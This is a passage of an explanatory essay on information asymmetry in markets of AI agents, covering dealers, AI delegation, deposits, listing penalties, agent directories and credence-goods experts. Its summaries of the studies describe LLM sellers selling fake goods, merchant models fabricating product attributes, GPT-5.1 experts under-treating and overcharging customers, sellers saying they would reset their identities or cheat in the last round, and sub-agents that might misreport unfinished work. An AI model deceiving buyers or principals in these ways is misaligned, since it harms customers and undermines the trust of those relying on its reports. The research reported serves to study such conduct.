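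The learners depart from the textbook in other ways, too:

- Hidden information makes them more competitive. Prices are higher when clients are better informed, but the dealers' profit per sale is lower. The most profitable sales, those of an asset that pays nothing, become rarer, so profits vary less and the benefit of a price cut is easier to detect. At a price of 4.9, the variance of profit is 1.81 with informed clients and 2.93 without. In the textbook, profit is zero in both cases.
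- When clients' personal needs vary more, a purchase says less about the payoff, and the textbook price falls. The learners' price rises, because their profits become noisier.
- They pass on bad news and keep good news. When Colliard and colleagues temporarily widened the gap between the two payoffs from 4 to 7, which makes clients' information more dangerous to dealers, the dealers raised their prices within a few hundred clients. When the gap shrank to 1, prices stayed where they were. A price that starts to lose money drops from the top of the table, whereas one that becomes more profitable only looks better than before.
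- They misjudge what one client's decision says about the asset. In a version where two clients arrive before the payoff is known, a purchase by the first suggests a high payoff, and a refusal suggests a low one. The learners raise the price too much after a purchase and lower it too little after a refusal. The second client therefore pays more than the first on average, when the textbook price would be lower.

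Q-learning is an old and simple method, and these numbers would not carry over to an LLM that can read about adverse selection. But any agent that learns from its own profits faces the same underlying difficulty. It sees how much it lost on a bad deal, but it has to experiment to discover the profit on a deal it never offered.

### Choosing AI systems by their labels

People have a similar difficulty when an AI system's quality is hidden. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, had 330 participants each make 30 yes-or-no judgements about whether a patch of skin was cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A good system was right 90% of the time and a bad one 15%. Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right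 about 55% of the time on their own, based on earlier studies. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents.

Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and nobody told the participants how many. A fresh set of ten appeared for every judgement, so that nobody could stay with a system that had worked. The experiment also varied what participants could see:

- With no disclosure, they saw only the systems' names.
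- With partial disclosure, they also saw each system's accuracy in tests. Every good system scored high, but so did one in three of the bad ones, whose flaws lay in their training data.
- With full disclosure, they saw a rating of the data as well, which was enough to identify every good system. Erlei and colleagues ran this condition only with nine bad systems, as a benchmark, and with 30 participants instead of the 50 in each of the others.

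Without disclosure, participants overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates did not improve with experience during the session. They delegated less when more systems were bad, but did not adjust enough. Across the conditions with no or partial disclosure, they delegated 60% of judgements when three systems were bad, 48% when six were, and 33% when nine were. With nine bad systems, one picked at random would be right 22.5% of the time, much less often than a coin toss.

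Showing the accuracy scores changed which systems people chose but did not significantly change how often they delegated. For every ten judgements, the scores added 1.2 correct answers when three systems were bad and 0.8 when six were. This was enough to offset a doubling of the bad systems from three to six, because the expected accuracy is similar in the two cases. Someone who picks at random when three systems are bad is right 67.5% of the time, compared with 65% for someone who picks among the high scorers when six are bad, since that group has four good systems and two bad ones.

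With nine bad systems, the scores added only 0.3 correct answers, too little to rule out chance. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may use the scores less well when bad systems are common. The scores are also less useful in that case, because three bad systems score as high as the single good one. Even a participant who always picks a high scorer gets a bad system three times out of four.

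Full disclosure removed the asymmetry, and participants avoided the bad systems almost completely. Yet they delegated only 57.7% of their judgements, even though a system that was right 90% of the time was available. On average, they earned 147 fewer coins than if they had delegated everything, a loss equal to about five correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as reasons, but did not test them against one another. Effort may also have discouraged delegation, because participants had to move the cursor over the systems one by one to find the good one.

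The bad systems in this experiment are unusually bad. They answer yes-or-no questions correctly 15% of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time. With more ordinary bad systems, careless delegation would do less harm, so labels would help less.

### Bad purchases or missing trades

In the dealers' market, the damage comes mainly from trades that don't happen. The dealers are less informed than their clients, but once trained they make a profit on average. A sale only transfers the payoff, so the surplus it creates is the client's personal need for the asset. At the textbook price, about 45% of clients buy, and the market realises roughly 92% of the surplus that would be possible if everyone knew the payoff. At a price of 4.97, about 29% buy, and the market realises roughly 80%. The dealers' failure to undercut each other therefore reduces the realised surplus by 12 percentage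 points, compared with 8 points for hidden information alone.

The kind of loss people face when choosing AI systems depends on how many of the systems are bad and on what people can see about them. The table gives rough estimates of how many correct answers participants lost over 30 judgements, compared with always making the better choice. The estimates assume that people are right 55% of the time on their own, delegate equally often with and without accuracy scores, and always pick a high scorer when they see the scores.

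| Bad systems in ten | Information shown | Right when delegating | Better choice | Share delegated | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Names only | 67.5% | Delegate | 60% | 1.5 |
| 3 | Accuracy | 81% | Delegate | 60% | 3.1 |
| 6 | Names only | 45% | Decide alone | 48% | 1.4 |
| 6 | Accuracy | 65% | Delegate | 48% | 1.6 |
| 9 | Names only | 22.5% | Decide alone | 33% | 3.2 |
| 9 | Accuracy | 34% | Decide alone | 33% | 2.1 |
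| 9 | Accuracy and data quality | 90% | Delegate | 58% | 4.4 |

Participants lost from bad purchases when deciding alone was better, and from missed good purchases when delegating was better. With six bad systems, showing accuracy scores changed the loss from the first kind to the second. People delegated almost as often as before, but this was now too little rather than too much. The largest loss occurred with nine bad systems under full disclosure. It consisted entirely of missed good purchases, and it was larger because there was more to gain. These participants still did much better than the others who faced nine bad systems, getting about three more answers in ten correct than those who saw only names.

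Ordinary LLM car buyers seem to lose mainly through bad purchases rather than missed trades, since the sceptical prompt brought them from heavy losses to near break-even without reducing the number of trades. It is harder to say how much surplus the market loses through missed trades, because Karten and colleagues define a payoff for buyers but not what a car is worth to its seller.

Both this market and the one studied by Erlei and colleagues also keep the mix of good and bad sellers fixed. Honest car sellers stay no matter how few bids they get, and good AI systems stay in the pool no matter how rarely people choose them. In these experiments, trades are therefore lost only when buyers turn them down. More trades would be lost if good sellers could leave, as they do in Akerlof's model.

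The choice of score matters when training a buyer in such a market, because a buyer can avoid every deceptive purchase by refusing every car. Karten and colleagues' measure of market integrity rises with the detection rate and falls with the rate of deceptive purchases, but it does not count the honestly described cars that a buyer refuses.

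## What makes a claim about quality believable

An honest seller in the used-car market could offer a wary buyer little more than a description, and a dishonest seller could write the same one. Economists have found several ways for honest sellers to set themselves apart. They all require that sellers lose more than they gain by making a false claim.

Mittal works this out for AI agents that hire one another. Suppose callers would pay 10 to a provider they knew to be reliable and 6 to one they knew to be unreliable, so an unreliable provider gains 4 by passing for a reliable one. If claims are free, every provider claims to be reliable and callers learn nothing. Suppose instead that callers trust only providers that hold a certificate. An unreliable provider won't fake one if that costs more than 4, and a reliable provider will get one if that costs less than 4. If the certificate costs a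 reliable provider 1, that provider ends up with 9 and an unreliable one with 6. Callers can tell the two apart, which makes this a separating equilibrium. The certificate also restores the incentive to be reliable. A provider gains 3 by becoming reliable, and will do so if the extra computing and testing cost less than that.

In *signalling*, the informed side takes a costly step before the deal. Michael Spence's 1973 example was education. Suppose employers would pay 2 to a productive worker and 1 to an unproductive one, and a year of study costs the productive worker 0.5 and the unproductive worker 1. If employers accept 1.5 years of study as proof of productivity, a productive worker spends 0.75 to gain 1, while an unproductive one would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. The proof works even if the course teaches nothing, but then the 0.75 is wasted.

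In *screening*, the uninformed side designs a choice or a test. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz analysed insurance this way in 1976. Insurers can't see who is careful, but they can offer full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low one, and careful customers prefer partial cover. The coding contracts that Barkan and colleagues offered to models, with $1 to win or lose, could screen agents too. An agent that succeeds 85% of the time makes an average of 70 cents per contract, and one that succeeds 40% of the time loses an average of 20 cents. But the weaker agent declines only if it knows its success rate is low, whereas a test also catches an agent that sincerely overestimates its ability.

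With *reputation*, a provider caught lying loses future business. Mittal estimates this loss at roughly δ/(1 − δ) × p × g, where g is the gain from passing as reliable for one period, p is the chance of getting caught in each period, and δ is the weight a provider gives to the next period relative to this one. At δ = 0.9 the loss is 9pg, so lying is unprofitable if the chance of getting caught exceeds one in nine. At δ = 0.5 the loss is pg, which can never exceed the gain. The estimate assumes that a provider keeps its name, which the used-car deceiver did not.

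A *warranty* backed by a deposit works faster. The seller stakes money on its claim and loses it if the claim is false. An honest seller gets the money back, so unlike Spence's students it pays almost nothing to be believed. But the buyer must be able to prove that a claim is false, and the seller must know its own quality. An overconfident agent would post the deposit in good faith and lose it, which compensates the buyer but gives no advance warning.

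### A deposit behind the claim

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests deposits in a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o (now an old model), trade for ten rounds. Each round, a seller has $18 to make goods, which cost $4 each for high quality and $2 each for low. The platform sets the price at $8 for goods advertised as high quality and $3 for those advertised as low. High-quality goods are worth $12 to buyers, and low-quality goods are worth $4. Buyers see the true quality only after paying, and then rate the seller up or down.

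In one version of the market, ratings are the only protection. In the other, a seller can also attach a "truth warrant" to a listing by putting down a deposit, which is $8 for a high-quality claim. A buyer who receives low quality can pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit.

| Made | Advertised as | Seller earns | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | High quality | $4 | $4 |
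| Low quality | Low quality | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality | High quality | $6 | −$4 |
| Low quality | High quality, with a warrant that the buyer challenges | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers challenge a share p of the false warrants, a warranted lie earns 6 − 8p dollars on average. An honest high-quality sale earns $4, so buyers must challenge more than a quarter of the false warrants to make lying less profitable than honesty.

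This threshold compares one unit with another, but fakes cost less to make, so a seller can produce more of them on the same budget. With $18, a seller can make nine fakes, or four high-quality goods and one low-quality good. If deposits don't count against the budget, nine warranted fakes earn 54 − 72p, while selling the other five goods honestly earns 17. For honesty to earn more, buyers have to challenge just over half of the lies. They have good reason to challenge them all, since a buyer who has seen the true quality is certain to win and gains $7.

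Lei and colleagues ran each condition five times. With ratings alone, buyers bought an average of 45.8 fakes out of 357 goods per run. With both ratings and warrants, they bought 14.0 out of 462. Seller profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and the buyers' total gain rose from $776 to $1,485. The sellers' budgets allow a surplus of at most $3,400 per run, so efficiency rose from 59% to 91%.

Less lying accounts for only a small part of the buyers' improvement. Each fake costs its buyer $4, so losses to fraud fell from $183 to $56 per run, which is $127 of the total improvement of $709. Most of the rest came from 149 additional high-quality goods. Sellers left more than a third of their budgets unspent in the market with ratings alone, but less than a tenth in the market with warrants. Lei and colleagues do not explain why. One reason may be that a seller could use its turn to reset its reputation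 instead of listing goods.

The totals also suggest that no seller lost a deposit. Fourteen fakes at $6 each make $84, which is the dishonest profit that Lei and colleagues report, and the buyers' total includes no compensation. Unless the totals omit forfeited deposits, the sellers who still lied either sold without a warrant or met buyers who did not challenge them.

Buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, regardless of the seller's rating or whether there was a warrant. Lei and colleagues point out that a seller maximizing profit would therefore have sold nine unwarranted fakes every round in both versions of the market. GPT-4o lied far less than that even with ratings alone, when fakes made up 13% of sales. This may be because its instructions said that a higher rating "may attract more buyers". The option of a warrant did change how GPT-4o behaved, but the experiment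 does not show that the deposits made lying unprofitable.

The deposit would matter if buyers reasoned as Akerlof's do. With ratings alone, they would refuse every high-quality claim, leaving each seller with nine honest low-quality sales, worth $9 a round. With warrants, they would refuse only the claims without one. Honest sellers would attach a warrant to their high-quality goods, and liars could not afford to do the same.

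In a ratings-only market, Lei and colleagues also interviewed the sellers every round about how they might exploit the system. All of them chose to switch to low quality if the round were the last, 63% chose to reset their identity, and only 16% planned to cheat while bad ratings were delayed. These figures depend heavily on how the questions were framed. The researchers asked about selling "Low Quality" to maximise profit in the last round, but asked whether sellers planned to "act dishonestly" while ratings were delayed. In the question about identities, they told every seller that it had a record of fraud. Human sellers do cheat more before they leave, though. In an eBay study that Lei and colleagues cite, negative feedback rose 44% before sellers left.

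In further runs, the sellers could message one another in a channel that opened with bad news about rising platform fees, a price war or an overdue loan.

| Opening message | Fakes, ratings alone | Fakes, with warrants | Buyers' gain, ratings alone | Buyers' gain, with warrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 | $776 | $1,485 |
| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0.0 | $1,432 | $1,584 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 | $1,351 | $1,450 |
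| Overdue loan | 9.6 | 1.0 | $1,447 | $1,565 |

Warrants nearly eliminated fakes except in the price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that this is because a price war reduces the profit on honest goods. But prices in the simulation never changed, so the sellers had only read about such a reduction. The number of fakes also varied widely across the five runs (mean 8.0, standard deviation 7.8), and the exception may disappear with more runs.

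Strangely, sellers under pressure lied much less than sellers under none. With ratings alone, the number of fakes was about a fifth of the baseline. Talking to one another might have made the sellers more honest, but the paper contradicts itself on whether sellers in the baseline could talk too. The baseline is also unstable. Lei and colleagues report 45.8 fakes per run for it, but 131.6 for the market where they interviewed sellers, which had the same rules. The warrants' effect has the same direction in every comparison, but its size is very uncertain.

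### Penalties when nobody can check the claim

A deposit is of little use if nobody can show that a claim was false. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* studies a platform that cannot check claims and sees only complaints. Thirty simulated merchants write listings for real products from brand catalogues. Each merchant sees some of the product's true attributes and may add others. An added attribute counts as a fabrication if the full record does not support it. Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash play the merchants.

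Asking merchants to be honest did not achieve much. When the prompt included instructions both to be honest and to win at all costs, between 43% and 93% of the merchants' additions were fabrications, depending on the model and the wording. Fabrication also worked on LLM buyers, who chose a listing with invented features over the honest version at least 80% of the time.

The platform in the study lowers a merchant's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

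penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the share of buyers who complain and c sets the overall strength. The threshold τ protects honest merchants. About 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and the penalty starts only at 7.5%. The slope λ is about 3.6, so the same excess of complaints costs a merchant with a perfect reputation 4.6 times as much as one with none. The reason for the difference is that buyers check a trusted merchant's claims less carefully, so each complaint against it stands for more deception.

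Both numbers require knowledge that a platform may not have. It can estimate the rate of mistaken complaints from the merchants with the fewest complaints, but only if nearly honest merchants are the largest group. In this market, most additions were false before the penalties began. The platform also can't tell from complaints how much less careful trusted merchants' buyers are, so the researchers had to assume a figure.

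Given those assumptions, honest merchants kept all their sales. Under five other penalty rules they kept between 89% and 96%, and the 89% came from the same formula without the threshold. Buyers were also better off than under any other rule, partly because merchants that lied lost reputation and therefore customers.

The penalty alone hardly changed what the merchants wrote. They lied less only when they also received a short note after any round in which their rating had fallen. The note reminded them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them, but didn't mention honesty. A comparison group faced no penalty and received a neutral note at the same points. When the note stayed in the merchant's memory, the share of additions that were false was lower than in the comparison group by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models and by 17 and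 34 points for the two closed ones. Without memory, the merchants went back to lying whenever their rating recovered. Explaining the rule in the prompt every round worked less well. The models reasoned about correcting themselves, but about half of their additions were still false.

The study attributes this to self-interest, since the merchants refrained from lying only when lying lost them sales. But no merchant received the specific note without also facing a penalty, so the note's wording may explain much of the effect. A principal who profits from false listings can also tell its agent to disregard such notes, but it can't avoid the loss of reputation as easily.

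A merchant might instead try to keep its complaints just below the threshold. The models fabricated 47% to 77% of their additions, overshot the threshold and lost their reputations, but a perfectly calculating merchant could get away with a little deception indefinitely. The method fails altogether if misled buyers complain less than one and a half times as often as satisfied ones. That could easily happen in expert services, where a customer may never learn that the advice was wrong and often has only its own past dealings with the expert to judge by.

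### Evidence in agent directories

Mittal's Trust Layer proposes adding evidence of quality to the public directories through which agents find one another. Besides naming a skill, such as summarising indemnification clauses, a listing would state, for instance, that the agent gets 91% of such summaries right, on which public benchmark and when, that accuracy falls for documents beyond about 8,000 tokens, which model version this applies to, and that the claim expires after 30 days. The listing needs this evidence to be a signal of quality, because anyone can write "91%".

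A caller could also send the agent test tasks whose answers it already knows. Mittal's simulation has two kinds of provider, one right 92% of the time and the other 55%. With ten test tasks and a pass mark of eight, about 96% of the good providers and 10% of the weak ones would pass. A weak provider would need ten attempts on average, so the test is hard to fake if each attempt requires a fee or a waiting period, but easy if the provider can keep retrying under new names.

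Testing every new provider on ten tasks takes a lot of work, and ten tasks are too few to distinguish an agent that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 95%. Mittal therefore adds attestation, in which an independent party tests the agent once and signs the result for all callers to use.

The obvious objection to attestation is that a caller that could not trust the provider now has to trust the attester instead, and a provider can bribe an attester. Users also have to trust the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, and attackers have compromised some of those companies.

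Mittal has three replies. An attester should publish the benchmark, the random seed and the full transcript, so that anyone can repeat the test and expose a made-up result. Callers who trust no attester can still run their own tasks, so if an attester is corrupt, they lose only the saving an honest one would have offered. Attesters can also post deposits, while callers compare an attester's predictions with the results they get and discount those that prove too optimistic. Trust then rests finally on the caller's own experience rather than on another authority.

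The first reply is the strongest where it applies, but it addresses fabricated results, not a biased choice of tests. Mittal concedes this, and also that collusion between a provider and an attester is profitable until callers have enough results of their own. The objection still holds for skills that have no cheap test others can repeat. A past test is also weak evidence of current quality. The Trust Layer would discard old evidence when a provider changes its model, but a provider can save money by changing the model without announcing it.

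Nobody has yet measured the Trust Layer in a live network. In Mittal's simulation, the share of providers that invest in reliability falls to nearly zero when claims are free to make, and settles at 58% when faking a claim costs one and a half times what it gains. The simulated providers follow the model's assumptions, so this result illustrates the theory but doesn't test it. Small providers may also be unable to afford the evidence for their claims. *Paying to Know* (2026), a proposal for markets in verified product information, warns that such markets can entrench established sellers who can afford to substantiate their claims.

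### Inspecting information before buying it

Buyers wouldn't need most of these devices if they could inspect the good before buying. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that inspection is a problem when the good is information, because a buyer can't tell what a report is worth without reading it, and after reading it has no need to pay.

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an LLM agent read information before buying it, then forget whatever it doesn't buy. In the paper's simulated market, the Information Bazaar, a buyer's agent posts a question and a budget, and sellers' agents reply with whole passages and their prices. The buyer's agent reads the passages and buys what seems worth the money. The market then erases the rest from the agent's memory, so only the purchased passages reach the principal.

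The passages came from 725 research papers, and each question had one passage known to answer it. Llama 2 and GPT-4 bought only that passage 17% to 18% more often when they could read the contents than when they saw only the titles. For GPT-3.5, the increase was 5%. Llama 2 also gave better answers for the same money when it could inspect passages. Its answers kept improving after it had spent about $50, whereas without inspection they stopped improving at that point. Some of the buyers' behavior was odd, and Llama 2 tended to avoid cheap passages, for example, but these models are several generations old. A more lasting limitation is that sellers must trust the market's operator to do the erasing.

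Inspection does not remove the whole asymmetry, either. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives the example of a buyer forecasting an event that it thinks has a 10% chance. A seller knows two facts. The first alone would raise the forecast to 40%, but both together would raise it only to 20%. If the buyer's payoff is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, then after reading, it would value the first fact alone at 0.31 and both together at 0.04. The seller therefore offers only the first. But the event's chance given both facts is 20%, so a forecast of 40% has a lower expected payoff (−0.59) than the original 10% (−0.54), and the buyer is worse off on average for buying a true fact, even after inspecting it.

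Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting the buyer's agent shop for information about the information before it decides. Another seller can then supply the missing fact. The agent has to keep what it learns. Suppose it is choosing between rice, which is unhealthy, and legumes, which are toxic when raw. While checking the warning about legumes, it learns that boiling removes the toxins. If it used that fact only to judge the warning and then discarded it, it would choose rice, although boiled legumes are the best meal. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer who does not yet know what sellers will offer should prefer their procedure to any other that uses only purchased information. They have also built a working server for the procedure.

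Others have worked on making the forgetting credible. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) places both sides' agents inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. If the agents agree, the invention and the payment change hands; otherwise, the hardware deletes everything. Suppose an invention is worth 100 with an investor's help and 40 without it. An inventor who fears theft reveals nothing and gets 40. Inside the sealed environment, the inventor can reveal everything and split the extra 60 evenly with the investor, receiving 70 in total. If the secret is valuable enough, breaking into the hardware becomes worthwhile, so the inventor should reveal only part of it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) develops the game theory of agents that can commit to forgetting, and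 identifies further uses in bargaining and one-time sharing of information.

These schemes need agents that reveal more when the environment is secure and less when it isn't. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models answer an investor's questions about an invention, and a judge model scored how much each answer revealed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described an ordinary environment and 0.45 when it included an unsupported claim that the environment was sealed. Adding a hardware certificate that confirmed the claim raised the average only to 0.47, and three of the ten models revealed less with the certificate than without it. When the certificate failed, the average fell to 0.09, and every model revealed less.

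An unsupported sentence in the prompt had about six times the effect of the proof. In theory, the sentence should have had no effect, because an investor who planned to steal the invention could write it too. Bottazzi and Park used neither sealed hardware nor real certificates, so the models that held back after a passed check were right to do so.

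## Hidden conduct: when the buyer cannot check what was done

An agent that has passed every test of its ability can still do poor work once someone hires it, a problem called moral hazard. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) gives an everyday example. Many AI companies charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word, so an agent trying to earn money for its company has a reason to write longer answers than the client needs.

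A client's options for dealing with hidden conduct depend on what it finds out later. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, sort goods by when buyers learn about them. Buyers can inspect clothes before paying. They have to drink a wine to judge it, but can choose another next time if they dislike it. With a credence good, buyers may never find out whether they got what they needed.

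Suppose an AI legal service offers a quick check of a contract by a small model and a full analysis by a large one, and decides for itself which of them each contract needs. It can cheat in three ways:

- *Under-treatment*: the contract contains a trap that only the full analysis would find, and the service runs the quick check.
- *Over-treatment*: the contract is a standard one, and the service runs the full analysis and bills for it.
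- *Overcharging*: the service runs the quick check and bills for the full analysis.

The customer may discover under-treatment when the trap takes effect. In the other two cases, nothing goes wrong with the contract, so the customer has no reason to suspect anything.

### Why equal markups signal honesty

Dulleck and colleagues studied this problem in a laboratory market with human participants. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Alexander Erlei and Lukas Meub put LLM agents into the same market. Four experts compete for four customers. Each customer is equally likely to have a serious or a minor problem and can't tell which. A basic treatment costs the expert 2 and cures only minor problems, while a full treatment costs 6 and cures both kinds. The customer gets 10 from a cure and nothing otherwise, but has to pay in either case.

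Each expert first posts a price for each of the two treatments, in whole numbers from 1 to 11. A customer then picks an expert, or stays out of the market and receives 1.6. The expert diagnoses the problem without error, treats it and sends the bill. The right treatment creates a surplus of 8 for a minor problem (10 − 2) and 4 for a serious one (10 − 6). The average is 6, so the group can earn at most 24.

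With no rules, a selfish expert always gives the basic treatment and charges the higher price, because the customer can't check either one. Customers who foresee this expect to be cured half the time, so they gain 5 minus the price on average. This is more than 1.6 only if the price is 3 or less. Competition drives the higher price down to 3, where the expert earns 1 and the customer earns 2. The four pairs together earn 12, half the maximum, because serious problems go uncured.

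Under *verifiability*, customers can see which treatment they got and pay the price for that one. The expert can no longer overcharge, but it can still pick the wrong treatment, and a selfish expert picks whichever has the larger markup (price minus cost). Customers can therefore predict its conduct from the price list:

| Prices (basic, full) | Markups | What a selfish expert does | Customer's average gain |
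|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 7 | 2 and 1 | Basic treatment for everyone | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| 3 and 8 | 1 and 2 | Full treatment for everyone | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| 3 and 7 | 1 and 1 | The right treatment | 10 − 5 = 5 |

An expert with equal markups gains nothing by cheating, and the theory assumes that the expert is then honest, so no one has to check the diagnosis. Prices of 3 and 7 offer customers the best deal that still leaves the expert a profit, so all experts should post them, and the group should earn 24.

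Under *liability*, the expert must cure the problem but can still charge the higher price for a basic treatment. Customers therefore look only at the higher price. Since the right treatments cost 4 on average, competition drives that price to 5, and the group again earns 24.

### GPT-5.1 as expert and customer

Erlei and Meub prompted the experts with either no objective or one of three: their own payoff, fairness between themselves and the customer, or the total payoff of both. All four experts in a market had the same objective, which customers couldn't see. The table shows the experts' average prices and whether customers bought in one-off markets, with 50 markets for each combination.

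| Expert's objective | No rules | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 and 8, nobody bought | 4 and 7, all bought | 8 and 8, all bought |
| Own payoff | 5 and 7, nobody bought | 5 and 9, nobody bought | 8 and 8, all bought |
| Fairness | 4 and 8, nobody bought | 6 and 8, nobody bought | 6 and 8, all bought |
| Total payoff | 2 and 6, nearly all bought | 2 and 3, all bought | 2 and 6, all bought |

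Most of the markets without liability collapsed. Experts given no objective were as dishonest as those told to maximise their own payoff. Both planned to give the basic treatment whenever they could, and to charge the higher price for it when the rules allowed. Experts given either of the other two objectives committed almost no fraud, apart from some over-treatment by the fair experts. Without liability, though, the fair experts still attracted no customers.

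Under verifiability, the customers ignored markups. Prices of 5 and 9 have equal markups of 3, so an expert has no reason to cheat, and an honestly treated customer gains 3 on average. Yet every customer rejected these prices and accepted 4 and 7, at which the expert earns more by under-treating and the customer can expect to gain 1, less than by staying out. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, earlier ran one-off markets with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, and found even less trade. Without liability, no customer bought from any expert, whatever the expert's objective.

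Erlei and Meub then let the same agents meet for 16 rounds, with 15 markets for each combination and no liability. Experts with no objective or a selfish one cut their prices over the first few rounds, and most customers began to buy. These experts' honesty did not improve in the same way, and in the market with no rules they under-treated virtually every serious problem.

In half of the markets, customers could recognise experts they had dealt with before. In theory, this makes no difference when everyone knows which round is last. Experts will cheat in round 16 regardless, so they have no reputation to protect in round 15, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In the simulations with no rules, however, reputation had a large reported effect, whose direction depended on the experts' objective. When experts were selfish, it lowered group income from about 15 to 9.75 per round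 and left customers with less than if they had stayed out of the market. It raised group income from 234 to 322 over the 16 rounds when experts had no objective.

These differences seem to come more from the mix of customers' problems than from reputation. Prices only move money between the two sides, so a group's income depends on how many customers buy and how many of them the experts cure. If half the problems are serious and everyone gets the basic treatment, a group can't average more than 12 per round, yet the selfish experts' groups averaged 15. The published prices and profits imply that only 31% of their customers had serious problems, compared with 53% in the groups with reputation. The last column below gives an estimate of what each group would have earned if half the problems had been serious and the agents had behaved the same way.

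| Expert's objective | Market | Reported income per round | Implied share of serious problems | Income with an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | No rules | 15.2 | 31% | 10.1 |
| Own payoff | No rules, reputation | 9.8 | 53% | 10.8 |
| Own payoff | Verifiability | 9.9 | 55% | 11.7 |
| Own payoff | Verifiability, reputation | 12.6 | 49% | 12.0 |
| None | No rules | 14.6 | 37% | 10.7 |
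| None | No rules, reputation | 20.2 | 27% | 12.7 |
| None | Verifiability | 8.0 | 60% | 11.9 |
| None | Verifiability, reputation | 15.2 | 42% | 12.0 |

Each row covers 960 customer visits or decisions to stay out. If every customer had drawn a new problem in every round, chance could not have produced such different mixes of problems, so the simulations may have reused a small number of draws. With an even mix, all eight groups would have earned between 10 and 13, close to the 12 that theory predicts for selfish experts under no rules. Reputation would still have helped somewhat where experts had no objective, because it reduced under-treatment from nearly 100% to 87% of serious problems.

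Experts told to care about fairness or total payoff did far better for the group, with incomes of 20 to 23 per round, but much of that came at their own expense. With no rules, the four experts that maximised total payoff lost about 60 between them over the 16 rounds, and no company would keep running such agents. Fair experts did better under verifiability, earning around 1 per round each, slightly more than selfish ones. But they competed only with other fair experts, so the simulations don't show whether a fair expert would survive next to a selfish one that undercuts it.

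The results also come from a single model told to "pretend" to be a participant. One sentence in the prompt changed it from an expert that almost always cheated to one that was almost honest. A company that profits from under-treatment could just as easily write the opposite sentence.

### How people behave in the same market

Erlei and Meub calculate that verifiability raised efficiency from 0.13 to 0.34 in Dulleck and colleagues' human markets, but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.09 in markets of GPT-5.1 agents with no objective. Efficiency is the share achieved of the possible income gain over everyone staying out of the market. The levels aren't comparable between people and agents, because the human experts also received 1.6 if they had no customers, so income if everyone stayed out was 12.8 for people and 6.4 for LLM agents. Without rules, actual income was nearly equal, at 14.3 for people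 and 14.6 for the agents. With verifiability, it rose to 16.6 for people and fell to 8.0 for the agents.

Most of the agents' fall came from the larger share of serious problems, so verifiability probably did not harm these markets, but it did not make the experts honest either. Human experts under-treated 73% of serious problems without verifiability and 53% with it, while GPT-5.1 under-treated all but a few in both cases.

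Customers tended to compare prices rather than markups, which helps explain this. Under verifiability, the experts they chose charged an average of 2.7 for the basic treatment and 5.5 for the full one. An expert loses 0.5 on every full treatment at those prices, so price competition had made honesty unprofitable. An expert that raised its full price to restore equal markups would have looked expensive to customers who didn't understand the reason for the higher price.

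Verifiability may still have saved customers money. With no rules, they paid 4.7 on average for what was nearly always the basic treatment. With verifiability, they paid 2.7. If the problems had been evenly mixed, a customer would have gained about 2.3 per round with verifiability, compared with 0.6 under no rules. The experts' average profit was 2.0 with no rules and 0.7 with verifiability.

Dulleck and colleagues, whose full experiment had 936 human participants, conclude that liability is crucial and that verifiability has "at best a minor" effect, although in theory either should be enough. The participants also did not follow the markup logic very closely. Markets with no rules worked partly because some experts were honest at their own expense.

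Trade was also more concentrated among LLM agents. Human experts with any customers had about 1.5 per round, while LLM experts had 2.5 to 4, because LLM customers tended to pick the same cheap expert. If that expert under-treats, nearly all the customers suffer at once.

Another possible remedy is to let customers see what the expert has been told to do. An expert that maximises total payoff has no reason to under-treat, since fully treating a serious problem raises total payoff by 4 and giving it only basic treatment lowers it by 2. Customers who know the expert has this objective can therefore buy as safely as under liability. Erlei tested this with people as customers and experts, and let the experts hand their decisions to Claude. Most did, and when they could also choose Claude's objective, the most popular choices were total payoff and own payoff. When customers could see the objective,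 experts who had chosen total payoff attracted most of the business, and the market did better than one with only human experts. This gain disappeared when the objective was hidden. The experiment guaranteed that the disclosed objective was the real one, but customers in an ordinary market would have to take that on trust.

### Delegation inside a multi-agent system

An agent that divides a task among others is in much the same position as the customer. Suppose an orchestrating agent asks a sub-agent to read forty company filings and report any lawsuits, and the sub-agent reports none. The orchestrator cannot see which filings the sub-agent opened, so it cannot tell whether the sub-agent read all forty or stopped after ten.

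Rauba and colleagues argue that economists' theory of principals and agents therefore applies to such systems. Their argument has four steps:

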